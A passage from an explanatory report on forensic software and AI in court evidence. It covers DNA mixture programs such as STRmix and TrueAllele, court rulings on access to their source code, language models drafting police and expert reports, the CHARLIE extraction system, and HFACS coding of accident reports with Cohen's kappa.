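The number of contributors can affect the result as much as anything the program does. If, for simplicity, we ignore the heights of the same two peaks, A and B, every combination of people who could produce exactly those peaks counts equally.

If two people contributed and the suspect has A and B, the other person can have any combination of those two alleles, with probability (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. Under the defence hypothesis, two unknown people must have only A and B between them, with at least one copy of each, which has probability 0.15⁴ − 0.1⁴ − 0.05⁴ = 0.0004. The ratio is 0.0225 / 0.0004, or about 56.

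| Suspect's alleles | Ratio if one person contributed | Ratio if two people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 56 |
| A and A | 0 (excluded) | 31 |

The second suspect can't be the only source because he does not have B. If there were two contributors, the other person could have supplied B, so the same two peaks are then evidence against him. A real program would also use the peak heights, which limits how much the result changes but does not prevent the change.

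Lemieux summarises testimony that Bode Technology, the private laboratory in the Caneiro case, tries to determine the number of contributors from the details of the investigation. It would be safer for the analyst to count peaks before hearing about the case. Five real alleles at one location, for example, require at least three contributors.

The ratio also depends on the choice of defence hypothesis. If the alternative source is the suspect's brother, the probability that he has both A and B is about 0.29, and the ratio at that location falls from 100 to about 3.4. This was relevant in Caneiro's case because the laboratory was comparing the DNA of five members of one family. STRmix can allow for relatives, but only if the analyst sets it to do so.

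### What the analyst can check

An analyst can check the program's inputs, such as which peaks are real and how many people contributed, and whether its result is plausible. For example, if one person clearly left most of the DNA, the program should give nearly all the weight to the genotype she can read from the tallest peaks.

STRmix also reports diagnostics, including the Gelman-Rubin figure, which measures how closely its eight chains agree. John Buckleton, who helped develop the program, testified in the Caneiro hearing that a value around 1.2 might be tolerable, but that the limit was arbitrary. He said the chains agree about 90% of the time, and otherwise one may diverge from the others. Agreement shows that the search has settled, but all eight chains use the same assumptions, so they will also agree on an answer distorted by assuming the wrong number of contributors.

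The analyst can't repeat hundreds of thousands of steps by hand. A determined specialist can come closer by reproducing the calculations for individual samples in a spreadsheet, but no laboratory could do that for every case. Steven Myers, a criminologist, did this with STRmix and found three coding errors, according to Buckleton.

An analyst can also rerun the program with different settings. TrueAllele's operator can add a contributor, allow more cycles or tell the program to account for degraded DNA. These adjustments are legitimate, but an analyst who tries several settings after seeing the suspect's ratio could choose the one that suits the case. The record should include every run, and the analyst should settle the number of contributors before comparing the mixture with the suspect's profile.

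A rerun of STRmix during the Caneiro hearing showed that a laboratory's rule for its analysts can determine whether someone is excluded from a sample. The Bode analyst, Danielle Reed, had excluded a member of the family by eye. During cross-examination, the defence lawyer entered that person as a possible contributor, and STRmix returned a ratio of 9,730 in favour of inclusion. Reed feared she had made a mistake, but after a break she explained the result. At one location, the program had used a placeholder for an allele it could not identify. Bode's earlier practice, which it had since dropped, allowed an analyst to exclude someone there if the other allele did not match.

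The ratio was below the level at which Bode reports an inclusion, so a correct report would still not have linked that person to the sample. But the original report had excluded someone the laboratory would no longer exclude. Osborne wants laboratories to decide, before buying a tool, what happens when a person disagrees with it. Bode could have run the software on everyone its analysts excluded by eye and investigated any disagreement.

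### Two answers from the same DNA

The Wakefield case began in 2010, when a man was strangled with an amplifier cord in his New York apartment. The state police laboratory tested the back of his shirt collar. It ignored the weakest peaks, which left usable results at only 4 of 15 DNA locations, and calculated a statistic of 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele used all the peaks in the same data and gave a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion.

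These figures are consistent. The laboratory estimated the share of unrelated people it would have been unable to exclude, and both results pointed towards the defendant, John Wakefield. His own expert agreed that his DNA was on the collar, but said it might have got there indirectly. Wakefield did not dispute that he had been in the victim's home. A larger ratio would not have helped the jury decide how his DNA reached the collar.

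*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) examines a federal case in which two programs gave opposing results for the same sample. STRmix found the evidence 24 times more probable if the suspect had not contributed to the sample. TrueAllele found it between 1.2 million and 16.7 million times more probable if he had, depending on the population used for the allele frequencies. Neither program had obviously malfunctioned, and Thompson traced the gap to small differences in their models, in the peaks they counted and in their estimates of how much DNA each person had left.

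The programs also produced different results in the New York prosecution of Nick Hillary, who was accused of murdering a twelve-year-old boy. TrueAllele had not linked him to the DNA, and prosecutors then obtained a STRmix result that did. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. Cybergenetics says its program, TrueAllele, helped to acquit Hillary.

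When two programs disagree about which side the evidence supports, this suggests that the sample is near the limit of what either can interpret, so a court should not simply choose the larger number or the better-known program. Running a second program on weak samples would reveal some of these cases but would miss errors that both programs share, and few defendants can pay for it.

### What validation covers

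A laboratory validates such a program by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the software can distinguish them from people who did not contribute. The New York State Police tested TrueAllele this way on mixtures of DNA from up to four people, including some mixtures with very little DNA. According to DiFiore, the program reliably distinguished donors from non-donors.

The New Jersey Appellate Division found this kind of testing insufficient, partly because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against, whereas a breathalyser reading can be compared with a blood test. The court was right about a single ratio, but a laboratory can check a large set of them. If the model is right, the average ratio for people who did not contribute to a mixture is no more than 1, so at most 1 in 1,000 of them can get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If a laboratory compared 100,000 non-contributors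 with its test mixtures and found 500 such ratios, it would know that the program was overstating the evidence.

No laboratory could run that check on a ratio of 170 quintillion, because it would take far more comparisons than there are people. Ratios that large depend on the model being right well beyond the range anyone has tested.

The kind of mixture matters too. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology accepted these programs for some three-person mixtures in which each person contributed at least 20% of the DNA. It called for more evidence on harder mixtures and for evaluation by groups that had not developed the software. Buckleton and colleagues responded with a study that pooled data from 31 laboratories. The study greatly widened the range of tests, but the program's developers were among its authors.

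In the June 2021 draft of *DNA Mixture Interpretation: A NIST Scientific Foundation Review*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that there was not enough public data for outsiders to judge how reliable mixture interpretation is, with or without software. Reliability depends on the number of people in the mixture, the amount of DNA, each person's share and how many alleles they have in common. An overall accuracy figure can hide poor results for some combinations of these factors, and laboratories had seldom published the results for individual samples that would show them.

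In Caneiro's case, the defence said Bode had never tested mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied less than 5% of the DNA. The prosecution pointed to testimony that Bode had tested some in which that share was as low as 3%. The number of those tests also matters, because a laboratory that runs 30 mixtures of a particular kind without an error could still have a true error rate of almost 10% for that kind.

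### The coding faults in STRmix

Users and developers have found coding errors in STRmix. Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, computer scientists who filed a brief in Pickett's case, counted at least 13. The best known was discovered in Queensland, Australia, in 2015, after nearly three years in the program. Heimdahl and Matthews said it affected 60 criminal cases and that authorities had to issue new likelihood ratios in 24 of them.

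The effect on those cases is disputed. The New Jersey Appellate Division wrote that STRmix had "produced false results in sixty cases", but the newspaper report it cited also said that the original and new ratios appeared to be the same. STRmix (2021) responded that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software. Buckleton later testified that the known errors were minor, that many did not affect the likelihood ratio, and that he knew of none that had affected a criminal proceeding. The Queensland error may well have changed the ratios very little, but a laboratory could establish that only by reviewing its cases.

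STRmix publishes a list of its errors and tracks changes between versions, so an expert can find out which faults the software had when a laboratory analysed a sample. TrueAllele's record is poorer. Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, testified in Wakefield's case that the program had gone through 25 versions and that his team had made no effort to preserve the earlier ones. If someone later found a defect, an expert would struggle to repeat an old analysis on the version that produced it.

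### Corey Pickett asks for the code

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara nearby and found guns and a ski mask along the routes they had run. Some DNA samples were too difficult to analyze with the usual methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. The company's TrueAllele software linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask, but did not link Ferrara to any sample.

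Pickett wanted to challenge the program at a *Frye* hearing on whether scientists generally accept it. He asked for the source code, which Cybergenetics treats as a trade secret.

Prosecutors and the state's attorney general said the code was unnecessary. They relied on 36 validation studies, the published method and rulings elsewhere that had accepted TrueAllele. Eighteen courts had already refused defence requests for its code. Perlin took the same view in Wakefield's case, saying that validation concerns the system's reliability and "not the text of the code".

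Pickett's side answered that the studies were not independent. Perlin had written six of the seven that had appeared in peer-reviewed journals and given professional guidance on the other. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, added that the software version used on Pickett's samples was newer than any of the validation studies the prosecution cited.

The company had offered to let Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, inspect the code, but on terms that were hard to accept. He would have to work under supervision and take notes by hand on 170,000 lines, and any breach would bring automatic liability of $1 million. Perlin himself estimated that reading all of the code, at ten lines an hour, would take about eight and a half years. Adams also wanted to run and test the program.

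In February 2021 the appeal court ruled for Pickett. It held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can have the code and the records of its development, under a protective order that keeps them confidential. The trial judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how to protect the company's secrets; and anything else particular to the case. The court sent the case back so that the hearing could continue after the defence had examined the code. It did not find TrueAllele unreliable. It also noted that prosecutors would need the same access if a defendant used TrueAllele to clear himself.

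The prosecutor asked the court to reconsider, saying the opinion had "relied on incorrect information", according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021).

### Wakefield loses the same argument

New York's highest court took up the question in April 2022, after a jury had convicted Wakefield of murder and robbery. *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022) recounts that in 2020 a slim majority of the court had faulted a trial judge for admitting another program's output without a full hearing.

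Wakefield had received a hearing. He argued that scientists could not generally accept a program whose code they had never seen. He also relied on the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. He said that because TrueAllele drew its own inferences, its code was his real accuser and Perlin was only a stand-in.

The majority disagreed on both points. DiFiore wrote that the validation studies and the approval of state scientific bodies were enough to show general acceptance, even though Perlin had taken part in many of the studies. The majority held that the report on Wakefield's DNA counted as testimony against him, but that the witness was Perlin, whom the defence could cross-examine. It reasoned that code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined" and that people had chosen the settings for the analysis.

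Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand because the other evidence was overwhelming, but she thought the trial judge should have excluded the TrueAllele results. She compared the company to a student who names the right equation and gives an answer without showing any work. She wrote that a teacher at least knows the correct answer, but here nobody did. Her comparison gives slightly too little credit to the validation studies, in which the testers knew whose DNA was in the mixtures. It applies better to the exact size of the ratio, which those tests can't confirm.

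| | Pickett, New Jersey | Wakefield, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the case | Before trial | After conviction |
| Defence evidence on the code | A detailed declaration from a software expert | No expert witness at the *Frye* hearing |
| Request for the code | A specific motion | A discovery demand, with no later motion showing a particular need |
| Result | Access under a protective order | No access, and the conviction stands |

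The two courts disagreed about how much validation studies prove, but both asked whether the defendant had shown a particular need for the code, and only Pickett had. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) describes whether a New York defendant could obtain the code under a protective order as an open question. Wakefield's loss does not rule that out for a defendant who makes a better request.

### What code review can find

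The best argument for code review comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that New York City's medical examiner used in thousands of prosecutions. Adams examined its code after a federal judge ordered its release. He found that when the frequencies of certain alleles at a location added up to more than 0.97, the program dropped that location from the calculation without any notice to the user. This could make the evidence against a defendant look stronger than it was. The published descriptions of the method did not mention this step. The medical examiner later phased the program out.

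FST had been through several validation studies. Tests may miss a rule like this if it applies to few samples, or if programmers add it after the tests, as one account suggests happened with FST. Someone reading the code can find the rule even if no test sample triggers it, and can then design samples that do.

Reviewers can't tell from the code whether the model suits real DNA. A program may implement its model perfectly but underestimate how often alleles drop out, an error that only tests on samples with known contributors will reveal. Reviewers also can't tell from the code that an analyst entered two contributors when there were three. Prosecutors in Pickett's case pointed out that the forensic guidelines call for testing rather than code review, and the court accepted that testing had first exposed the errors in STRmix.

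The developers are right that a clean code review would not make a program reliable, and that good test results are more informative if a court can have only one of the two. But their argument is strongest when other people have tested the same version on similar mixtures. When those conditions don't hold, as Upturn said they did not for Pickett, a defendant can reasonably ask for a code review. Myers's spreadsheet suggests an easier option for some cases, in which an outsider uses the published formulas and the intermediate results to recalculate a sample and look for discrepancies without reading the whole program.

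### Rulings since Pickett

Since the Pickett decision, New Jersey's courts have ruled against one program and for another. In *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), the Appellate Division reversed Rochat's convictions because prosecutors had relied on FST without showing that scientists generally accepted it, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research site.

In February 2023 the state's supreme court replaced the *Frye* test in criminal cases with one closer to the federal standard. Judges now look directly at testing, error rates and standards, as well as general acceptance. Lemieux applied the new test to STRmix in March 2025, in the case of Paul Caneiro, who was charged with murdering four members of one family. Caneiro's experts had been able to examine the code of both versions of STRmix used in the case.

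His lawyers argued that software with such serious consequences should meet the standards for safety-critical systems, including testing by people who are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. Buckleton replied that the relevant engineering standard was voluntary. He said separate teams write and test STRmix, and that the programmers are civil servants on fixed salaries. But the same government institute manages the testing, and STRmix earns money from licences, so its testers are less independent than outside testers would be.

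Lemieux heard twelve days of testimony and argument and admitted the evidence. He found STRmix reliable in general, as used in both laboratories, and as applied to the samples in the case. He was unimpressed that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential but had not completed one. The prosecution said their inspections of the code had revealed no errors.

Caneiro's lawyers had the access to the code that Pickett fought for and Wakefield never got, but the court still admitted the evidence. They filed their motion in March 2022, inspected the code over three days that November and did not get a ruling until March 2025. In the meantime, the state police analysed two more samples with a newer version of STRmix, and the state's supreme court ordered the hearing to cover that version too. STRmix has a new release every year, so a review of one version will usually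 be out of date before a court has finished considering it.

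## Language models in expert reports, police reports and digital evidence

Experts and police now use language models to check calculations, draft reports and pull facts out of case files. The models return finished sentences that are easy to read but hard to check, because they do not show how the model got from the evidence to the wording. With a DNA program, the analyst can at least list the settings behind the number it returns.

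### What changes when the tool writes prose

Suppose a witness says on a recording, "He had something in his hand, maybe a phone. I only saw him from behind." A model might turn this into "The witness saw the suspect holding an object." In one step, it has selected part of the statement, shortened it, and inferred that the man was the suspect. The sentence is almost right, but it omits the possible phone and the view from behind, and a reader of the report can't tell that the witness mentioned either.

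A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, choosing one and repeating. Chatbots usually choose partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the model gives "object" a probability of 70% and "phone" 30%, about three drafts in ten will mention a phone. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the object was a phone, a model that always writes "object" will leave out that detail every time.

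Omissions are harder to find than false statements. Suppose a recording contains 40 relevant facts, and the model's draft report includes 30 of them and adds two false statements. An officer who checks every statement in the draft against the recording will catch both false ones, but the report will still lack 10 facts. To find those, the officer has to go through the whole recording and look for each relevant fact in the draft, which may take as long as writing the report from scratch.

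Models can also fill gaps in the evidence with invented details. In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) asked ChatGPT to reconstruct a user's activity from incomplete Android memory images. Its timeline looked complete but included invented activity, whereas a human investigator marked the gaps. The study is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because it covered only about 20 cases or prompts, the prompts it quotes are short, and researchers from Sudhakaran and Kshetri's own laboratory judged the answers. An investigator could reasonably expect fewer inventions from a newer model with more careful instructions, but would still need to check for them.

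### The forgotten prompt in Matter of Weber

The best-known ruling on an expert's use of a chatbot comes from a family dispute over a trust in Saratoga County, New York. Susan Weber managed the trust for her nephew Owen. She kept the trust's property on Cat Island in the Bahamas until 2022, when she sold it for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money.

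In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), one party's expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what a trust had lost. He assumed a sale in 2004 that would have left $250,000 to invest, and used the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund to estimate how the money would have grown. The judge records that Ranson cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. Ranson could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used, or explain how it reached an answer.

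The court then used three of its own computers to ask Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000, and none matched Ranson's figure. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were not large but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in a damages claim. It matters more that their closeness does not show that any of them is right, because all three could share the same mistake. There was an easy way to check. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the fund's return in the first year, *r*<sub>2</sub> its return in the second, and so on, the final value is

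$250,000 × (1 + *r*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 + *r*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 + *r*<sub>n</sub>).

Copilot's figures imply average growth of about 8.6% a year. Anyone could check that rate by entering the fund's published returns in a spreadsheet, and everyone would get the same result.

The court also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. The replies recommended having experts verify the results, which Schopf took as a sign that the developers recognised the need for human supervision. But those replies were also generated text, so they are poor evidence of how well Copilot calculates, regardless of their content.

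Ranson insisted that experts in his field generally accept using such tools to draft reports, but he could not name a publication to support that claim. Schopf contrasted this with the Wakefield case, in which the court examined the DNA software's mathematics and the published studies at a full *Frye* hearing. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing.

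The ruling is well known but has limited legal force. Ranson's damages evidence had already failed for other reasons. He had started counting in 2004, although the trust did not acquire the property until 2008, and his supplementary report ignored the money from the actual sale. Owen had also failed to prove that his aunt did anything wrong. A county court's rule does not bind other courts, and this one covers only evidence "generated by" AI, which the court distinguished from material that a person prepares with AI assistance. A lawyer could argue that a cross-check like Ranson's falls outside the rule because it is only assistance.

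*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that no special rule for AI was necessary. An expert who calculates returns in Excel would probably have to disclose the spreadsheet so that the other side could check it, and an expert who asks a chatbot should likewise disclose the queries. The principle seems right, and it avoids arguments about what counts as AI. But an expert who uses a chatbot also has to keep its answers, because rerunning a query may produce a different answer with no steps to check, whereas the other side can rerun a spreadsheet and see every step.

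### The score nobody could explain

The same problem arises with software that produces scores instead of text. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case in the federal court in Delaware, NuVasive's damages expert relied on a "Combined Patent Impact" score from Derwent, a supplier of patent data. Derwent calculates the score with a proprietary algorithm, and the expert admitted that he did not know how it worked.

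In March 2025 Judge Richard Andrews excluded the expert's opinion under Rule 702, according to the law firm Panitch Schwarze's *Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information*. He reasoned that nobody could test Derwent's conclusion about the patents' value. He considered the expert's ignorance "disqualifying on its own", and was especially concerned that Derwent's machine-learning tools seemed to have listed the wrong company as the owner of one of the patents.

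Panitch Schwarze concludes that damages experts, at least, should not rely on AI-generated output in their reports, but the ruling does not require this. Analysts who use STRmix also can't repeat its calculations by hand, but they can explain what it calculates and cite its validation tests. NuVasive's expert could offer nothing comparable for the patent score.

An expert who cannot account for a tool's output has left the judgement to the tool. To account for it, the expert must be able to explain what the tool measured, what information it used and how often it is wrong on similar problems, but does not need to know every line of code. The expert should also be able to describe a result that would have made them reject the tool's answer.

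### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report comes at the start of a case, unlike an expert's report, which usually comes late. Prosecutors read the police report when they decide on charges, and defence lawyers often have little else when they advise a client on a plea. In 2024 Axon, a large supplier of body cameras, began selling Draft One, a program that writes a first version of the police report.

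The program transcribes the sound from the officer's body camera and sends the transcript to a language model, which turns it into a narrative. It does not use the video, so if a suspect silently raises his hands, this appears in the draft only if someone mentions it aloud. The officer must fill in or delete bracketed gaps in the draft, which mark details the recording did not supply. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records system.

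When police in Heber City, Utah, tested report-writing software, it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog. The department explained that the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. An officer reviewing a draft will easily catch an error like that, but may not notice that a bystander's remark has been attributed to the suspect.

Axon lets departments turn on a feature that inserts obvious errors into draft reports, which the officer has to remove before finishing. This can catch officers who sign without reading, but it can't show whether they would notice a plausible mistake, because an officer can spot a ridiculous sentence without remembering the incident or replaying the recording. A stricter test would be to change one ordinary detail, such as who spoke first, in each of a sample of drafts and have a supervisor correct any report in which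 the officer missed the change.

It also matters whether officers record their own account before they see the AI draft. An AI-drafted report is at Level 3 or above on the scale that Swofford and Champod proposed for forensic algorithms, because the officer sees the output before writing anything. A police report is partly a record of what the officer remembers, and a fluent draft may change that memory or replace it. The officer could dictate a short account before opening the draft, so that a lawyer could later compare the two. But this would take up some of the time that the software is supposed to save, and the software may not save much. In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Adams and colleagues (2024) found that officers with Draft One did not finish their reports any faster.

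The main dispute is over what happens to the model's original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep it after an officer copied out the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a report contains a false statement, nobody can establish without the draft whether the model wrote it and the officer missed it, or the officer added it.

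California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, closes much of this gap. If a California officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report:

- The report must state that AI helped to write it and name the program.
- The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.
- The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
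- The department must also record who used the program and which video or audio it worked from.

The law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's own statement. This addresses a reasonable objection to keeping drafts, which is that a defence lawyer could attack an officer over a mistake that the model made and the officer corrected. But the law still relies on a signature to show that the officer reviewed the draft, and a signature does not show how long the officer spent on it.

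The original recording is still the best check on an AI-drafted police report. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) explains that when the accused in a Bulgarian case challenges the transcript of a secret recording, the court must obtain the original, let the parties listen to it and compare it with the transcript. If the transcript and the recording differ, the court appoints an audio expert. A similar rule would make even more sense for AI-drafted police reports, because they summarise a transcript and are therefore one step further from the recording.

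### CHARLIE links each value to a passage

A police laboratory in Brazil has built a system that makes this kind of checking easier. *CHARLIE* (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts facts from the reports of the Forensic Institute of the Civil Police in the Federal District. The program runs entirely on the institute's own computers and uses Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download.

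The program divides every report into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 100. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the program converts the question in the same way and finds the 100 passages with the most similar numbers. A second model compares each of these passages with the question more closely and keeps the 25 that match best. The language model receives only those passages and answers from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

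For a large task, the program splits the request into small questions. It asks about each fact in each report separately, so finding six facts in each of 2,000 accident reports takes 12,000 questions. It puts each answer in a table with a link to the source passage. If it finds no answer, it must record a blank instead of guessing. It then checks for missing fields and inconsistencies, and can run the process again before writing a summary or producing the final table.

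Keeping extraction separate from writing is the best feature of the design. A reviewer who doubts a value in the table can check it against one passage, while checking a sentence in a long summary may mean searching the whole file. Blanks in the table also make some omissions visible, which ordinary prose can't do, but only for facts that someone thought to ask about. If the analyst's list does not include road lighting, the table will not show that this information is missing.

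Carneiro and colleagues evaluated CHARLIE through two case studies. In one, it extracted details such as location, collision type and injury severity from about 2,000 traffic accident reports a year. The institute has used the results in its annual reporting for four years running to find clusters of accidents and dangerous stretches of road. In the other, it looked for patterns in reports on femicides, including the weapons used and the relationship between victim and killer. The authors describe the evaluation as qualitative and give no accuracy figures, so the studies show that the institute found the system useful but not how many of the extracted values were wrong.

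CHARLIE logs its questions, the passages it retrieved, its intermediate answers and the final output. Carneiro and colleagues consider this traceability sufficient for forensic audit and judicial scrutiny. The log lets an outsider reconstruct what the program did, but the answer can still be wrong even if the log is complete. For example, an accident report might record on page 2 that a motorcyclist went to hospital with minor injuries, and on page 9 that he died there. The program could enter "minor" and link to page 2. A reviewer who followed the link would find that the passage supports the entry, and would miss the death unless she read on.

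A blank is just as uncertain. The paper acknowledges that the program may return one even when the information is in the file, because the search ranked the relevant passage too low. The log would show which passages the model received, but not that a better one existed.

The logs also don't prove that anyone checked the results. Carneiro and colleagues write that analysts review all outputs before using them officially, but the logged steps they list cover only the program's work, not the analysts' decisions. A full review of 12,000 values, at 30 seconds each, would take 100 hours, even if analysts checked only the linked passages.

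An analyst could check a random sample against the complete reports instead. If she found no errors in 300 values, the true error rate would probably be below about 1%, which still allows for up to around 120 wrong values in the table. That may be accurate enough for a map of dangerous roads, where a few scattered mistakes will not change which junctions stand out, but not for a prosecution, which may depend on one of the wrong values. Anyone using CHARLIE's output in an individual case should treat each value as provisional and read the whole report behind it.

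### Nobody has tested the reviewers

Most proposals for using language models in investigations rely on a human reviewer to catch the models' errors. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that this works. They reviewed 74 studies, mostly on tools that gather and analyse public information such as social media posts, and examined 48 in detail.

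The review found that researchers had proposed human oversight in five of nine areas of use but had not fully tested it in any of them. None of the studies of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own tools and carry out several steps, had measured whether human reviewers caught the agents' mistakes. More than 20 studies named invented content as a serious concern, but only one measured how often it occurred in a system for this kind of work. That study found a rate of 4% on a private, carefully selected collection of documents.

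The review's most worrying evidence is an earlier experiment in which Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model, to write fake reports about cyber threats. Ten professional threat hunters who judged a mixture of fake and genuine reports accepted most of the fakes, and were as likely to accept a fake report as a genuine one.

As in the burglary example in the first section, a report that passes review is no more likely to be true than an unreviewed one if the reviewer accepts 70% of the true reports and 70% of the false ones.

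Ten people are too few to establish a general rate, and the researchers designed the fakes to deceive. Someone checking a summary usually has the original file and can compare the two. The experiment is therefore best read as a warning against judging a text by whether it sounds right. Modern models write far more convincingly than GPT-2, so that kind of review has probably become less reliable.

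Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help collect and sort information while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. Their evidence better supports the models' role than the analysts'. They cite an evaluation based on a real security team's workflow, in which models sorted articles adequately but none wrote acceptable reports on who was behind a complex attack. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Even if they do not, the evaluation gives a good reason to have analysts review a model's work but does not show that they will find its mistakes.

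A laboratory could use closed cases to test, at fairly low cost, how well analysts catch errors in model-written summaries and whether links to the source passages help. It would have a model summarise the cases, then alter some summaries by changing a date, removing a qualification or leaving out a witness. Analysts would review the summaries under normal time pressure, some with links and some without. The laboratory would count the altered details they caught and the correct details they wrongly changed. It should score omissions separately, because links probably help analysts catch false statements much more than missing ones.

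### The minimum record

Until someone runs such tests, other people need to be able to repeat the review, which requires a record of it. The software should create that record automatically as the reviewer works. Ranson could not remember his prompt when he testified, and most people would struggle to reconstruct a long chatbot exchange months later.

| What to keep | What it lets someone check | Does SB 524 require it? |
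|---|---|---|
| Source files and their hashes | Whether the model worked from the same evidence the court has | It requires a record of the footage, but not hashes |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update or a setting could explain the result | Only the name of the program |
| Prompts, including the vendor's hidden instructions | Whether the wording steered the answer | No |
| All outputs, including rejected ones | Whether the user chose among different answers | Only the first draft |
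| Human edits and the reasons for them | What the reviewer changed, and why | No, although comparing the first draft with the report shows the changes |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the code. An expert who notes a recording's hash before giving the recording to a model can later prove which version the model received.

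Rejected outputs matter because a user can ask the same question repeatedly and report only the answer he prefers. Suppose an investigator asks whether a text message is a threat, and the model answers yes in 40% of runs. If he asks five times, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92%. A report that includes only a yes will seem to firmly support his suspicion, whereas the full record would show that the model usually answered no.

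Reasons for edits can be short. A defence lawyer who reads "Replayed audio, bystander speaking" knows which part of the recording to check. Explaining every spelling change would waste time, so a department could require reasons only for edits that alter who did or said something, when it happened, or how certain it is.

Such a record would reveal more about police work and confidential files than a finished report does, so courts may sometimes need to restrict who sees it, as a New Jersey court did with TrueAllele's code. American rule-makers are considering a rule on AI evidence offered without an expert. A party that had kept no record would struggle to show that such evidence was reliable.

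Even a complete record does not guarantee that someone can repeat the analysis. An institute that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can store the exact version and use it again years later. A police department that rents access to a company's model can't use it again after the company withdraws it, and the saved outputs are then the only evidence of what the model wrote.

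## Classifying the causes of accidents from written reports

CHARLIE, the Brazilian program described in the previous section, extracts facts that an accident report usually states outright, such as where a crash happened. Other programs are designed to label the cause of an accident. Identifying a cause requires a judgement about the whole report, and two competent people can disagree about the cause after reading the same report.

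### Why agencies code accidents

A safety agency may want to know whether fatigue causes more accidents than it did ten years ago, but rereading ten years of reports would take too long. Analysts therefore code each report by choosing labels from a fixed list, so that a computer can count them. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, for example, collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Each record has a written account and coded fields for details such as weather, flight phase and human factors, according to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026).

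The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann introduced in 2000, is one of the most widely used schemes in aviation. It has four levels. Unsafe acts are the errors and rule violations of the people closest to the accident. Preconditions are circumstances that made those acts more likely, such as tiredness or bad weather. Unsafe supervision covers failures by those people's supervisors, and organisational influences cover decisions about money, rules and priorities. The upper levels are meant to make investigators look for causes beyond the pilot's actions.

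Here is a short invented report:

*The pilot of a rented light aircraft touched down halfway along a short, wet runway and ran off the end. She had slept for five hours. She had considered abandoning the landing and trying again, but was late returning the aircraft. The flying club fines members for late returns and had not checked her short-runway landings for 14 months.*

| HFACS level | Investigator A | Investigator B |
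|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Skill-based error: she misjudged where she would touch down | Decision error: she continued a landing she should have abandoned |
| Precondition | Wet runway | Fatigue |
| Unsafe supervision | None | The club let her fly without a recent check |
| Organisational influence | None | The fine encouraged pilots to hurry |

Both investigators can defend their choices. A could say that five hours' sleep does not prove that tiredness affected the landing, and B could say that any pilot can misjudge a landing and the mistake was to carry on. The report does not show which of them is right, but A's codes would lead to more landing practice, while B's would lead to the club dropping the fine.

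### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who code the same reports will agree on some of them by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that discounts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If 90 of 100 crash reports describe crashes away from an intersection, a model that labels every report "not at an intersection" is right 90 times. Chance agreement is the probability that the model's labels and the correct labels would match if they were unrelated, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

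A second model finds five of the ten intersection crashes and wrongly adds five others.

| | Always "not at an intersection" | Finds half the intersection crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 |

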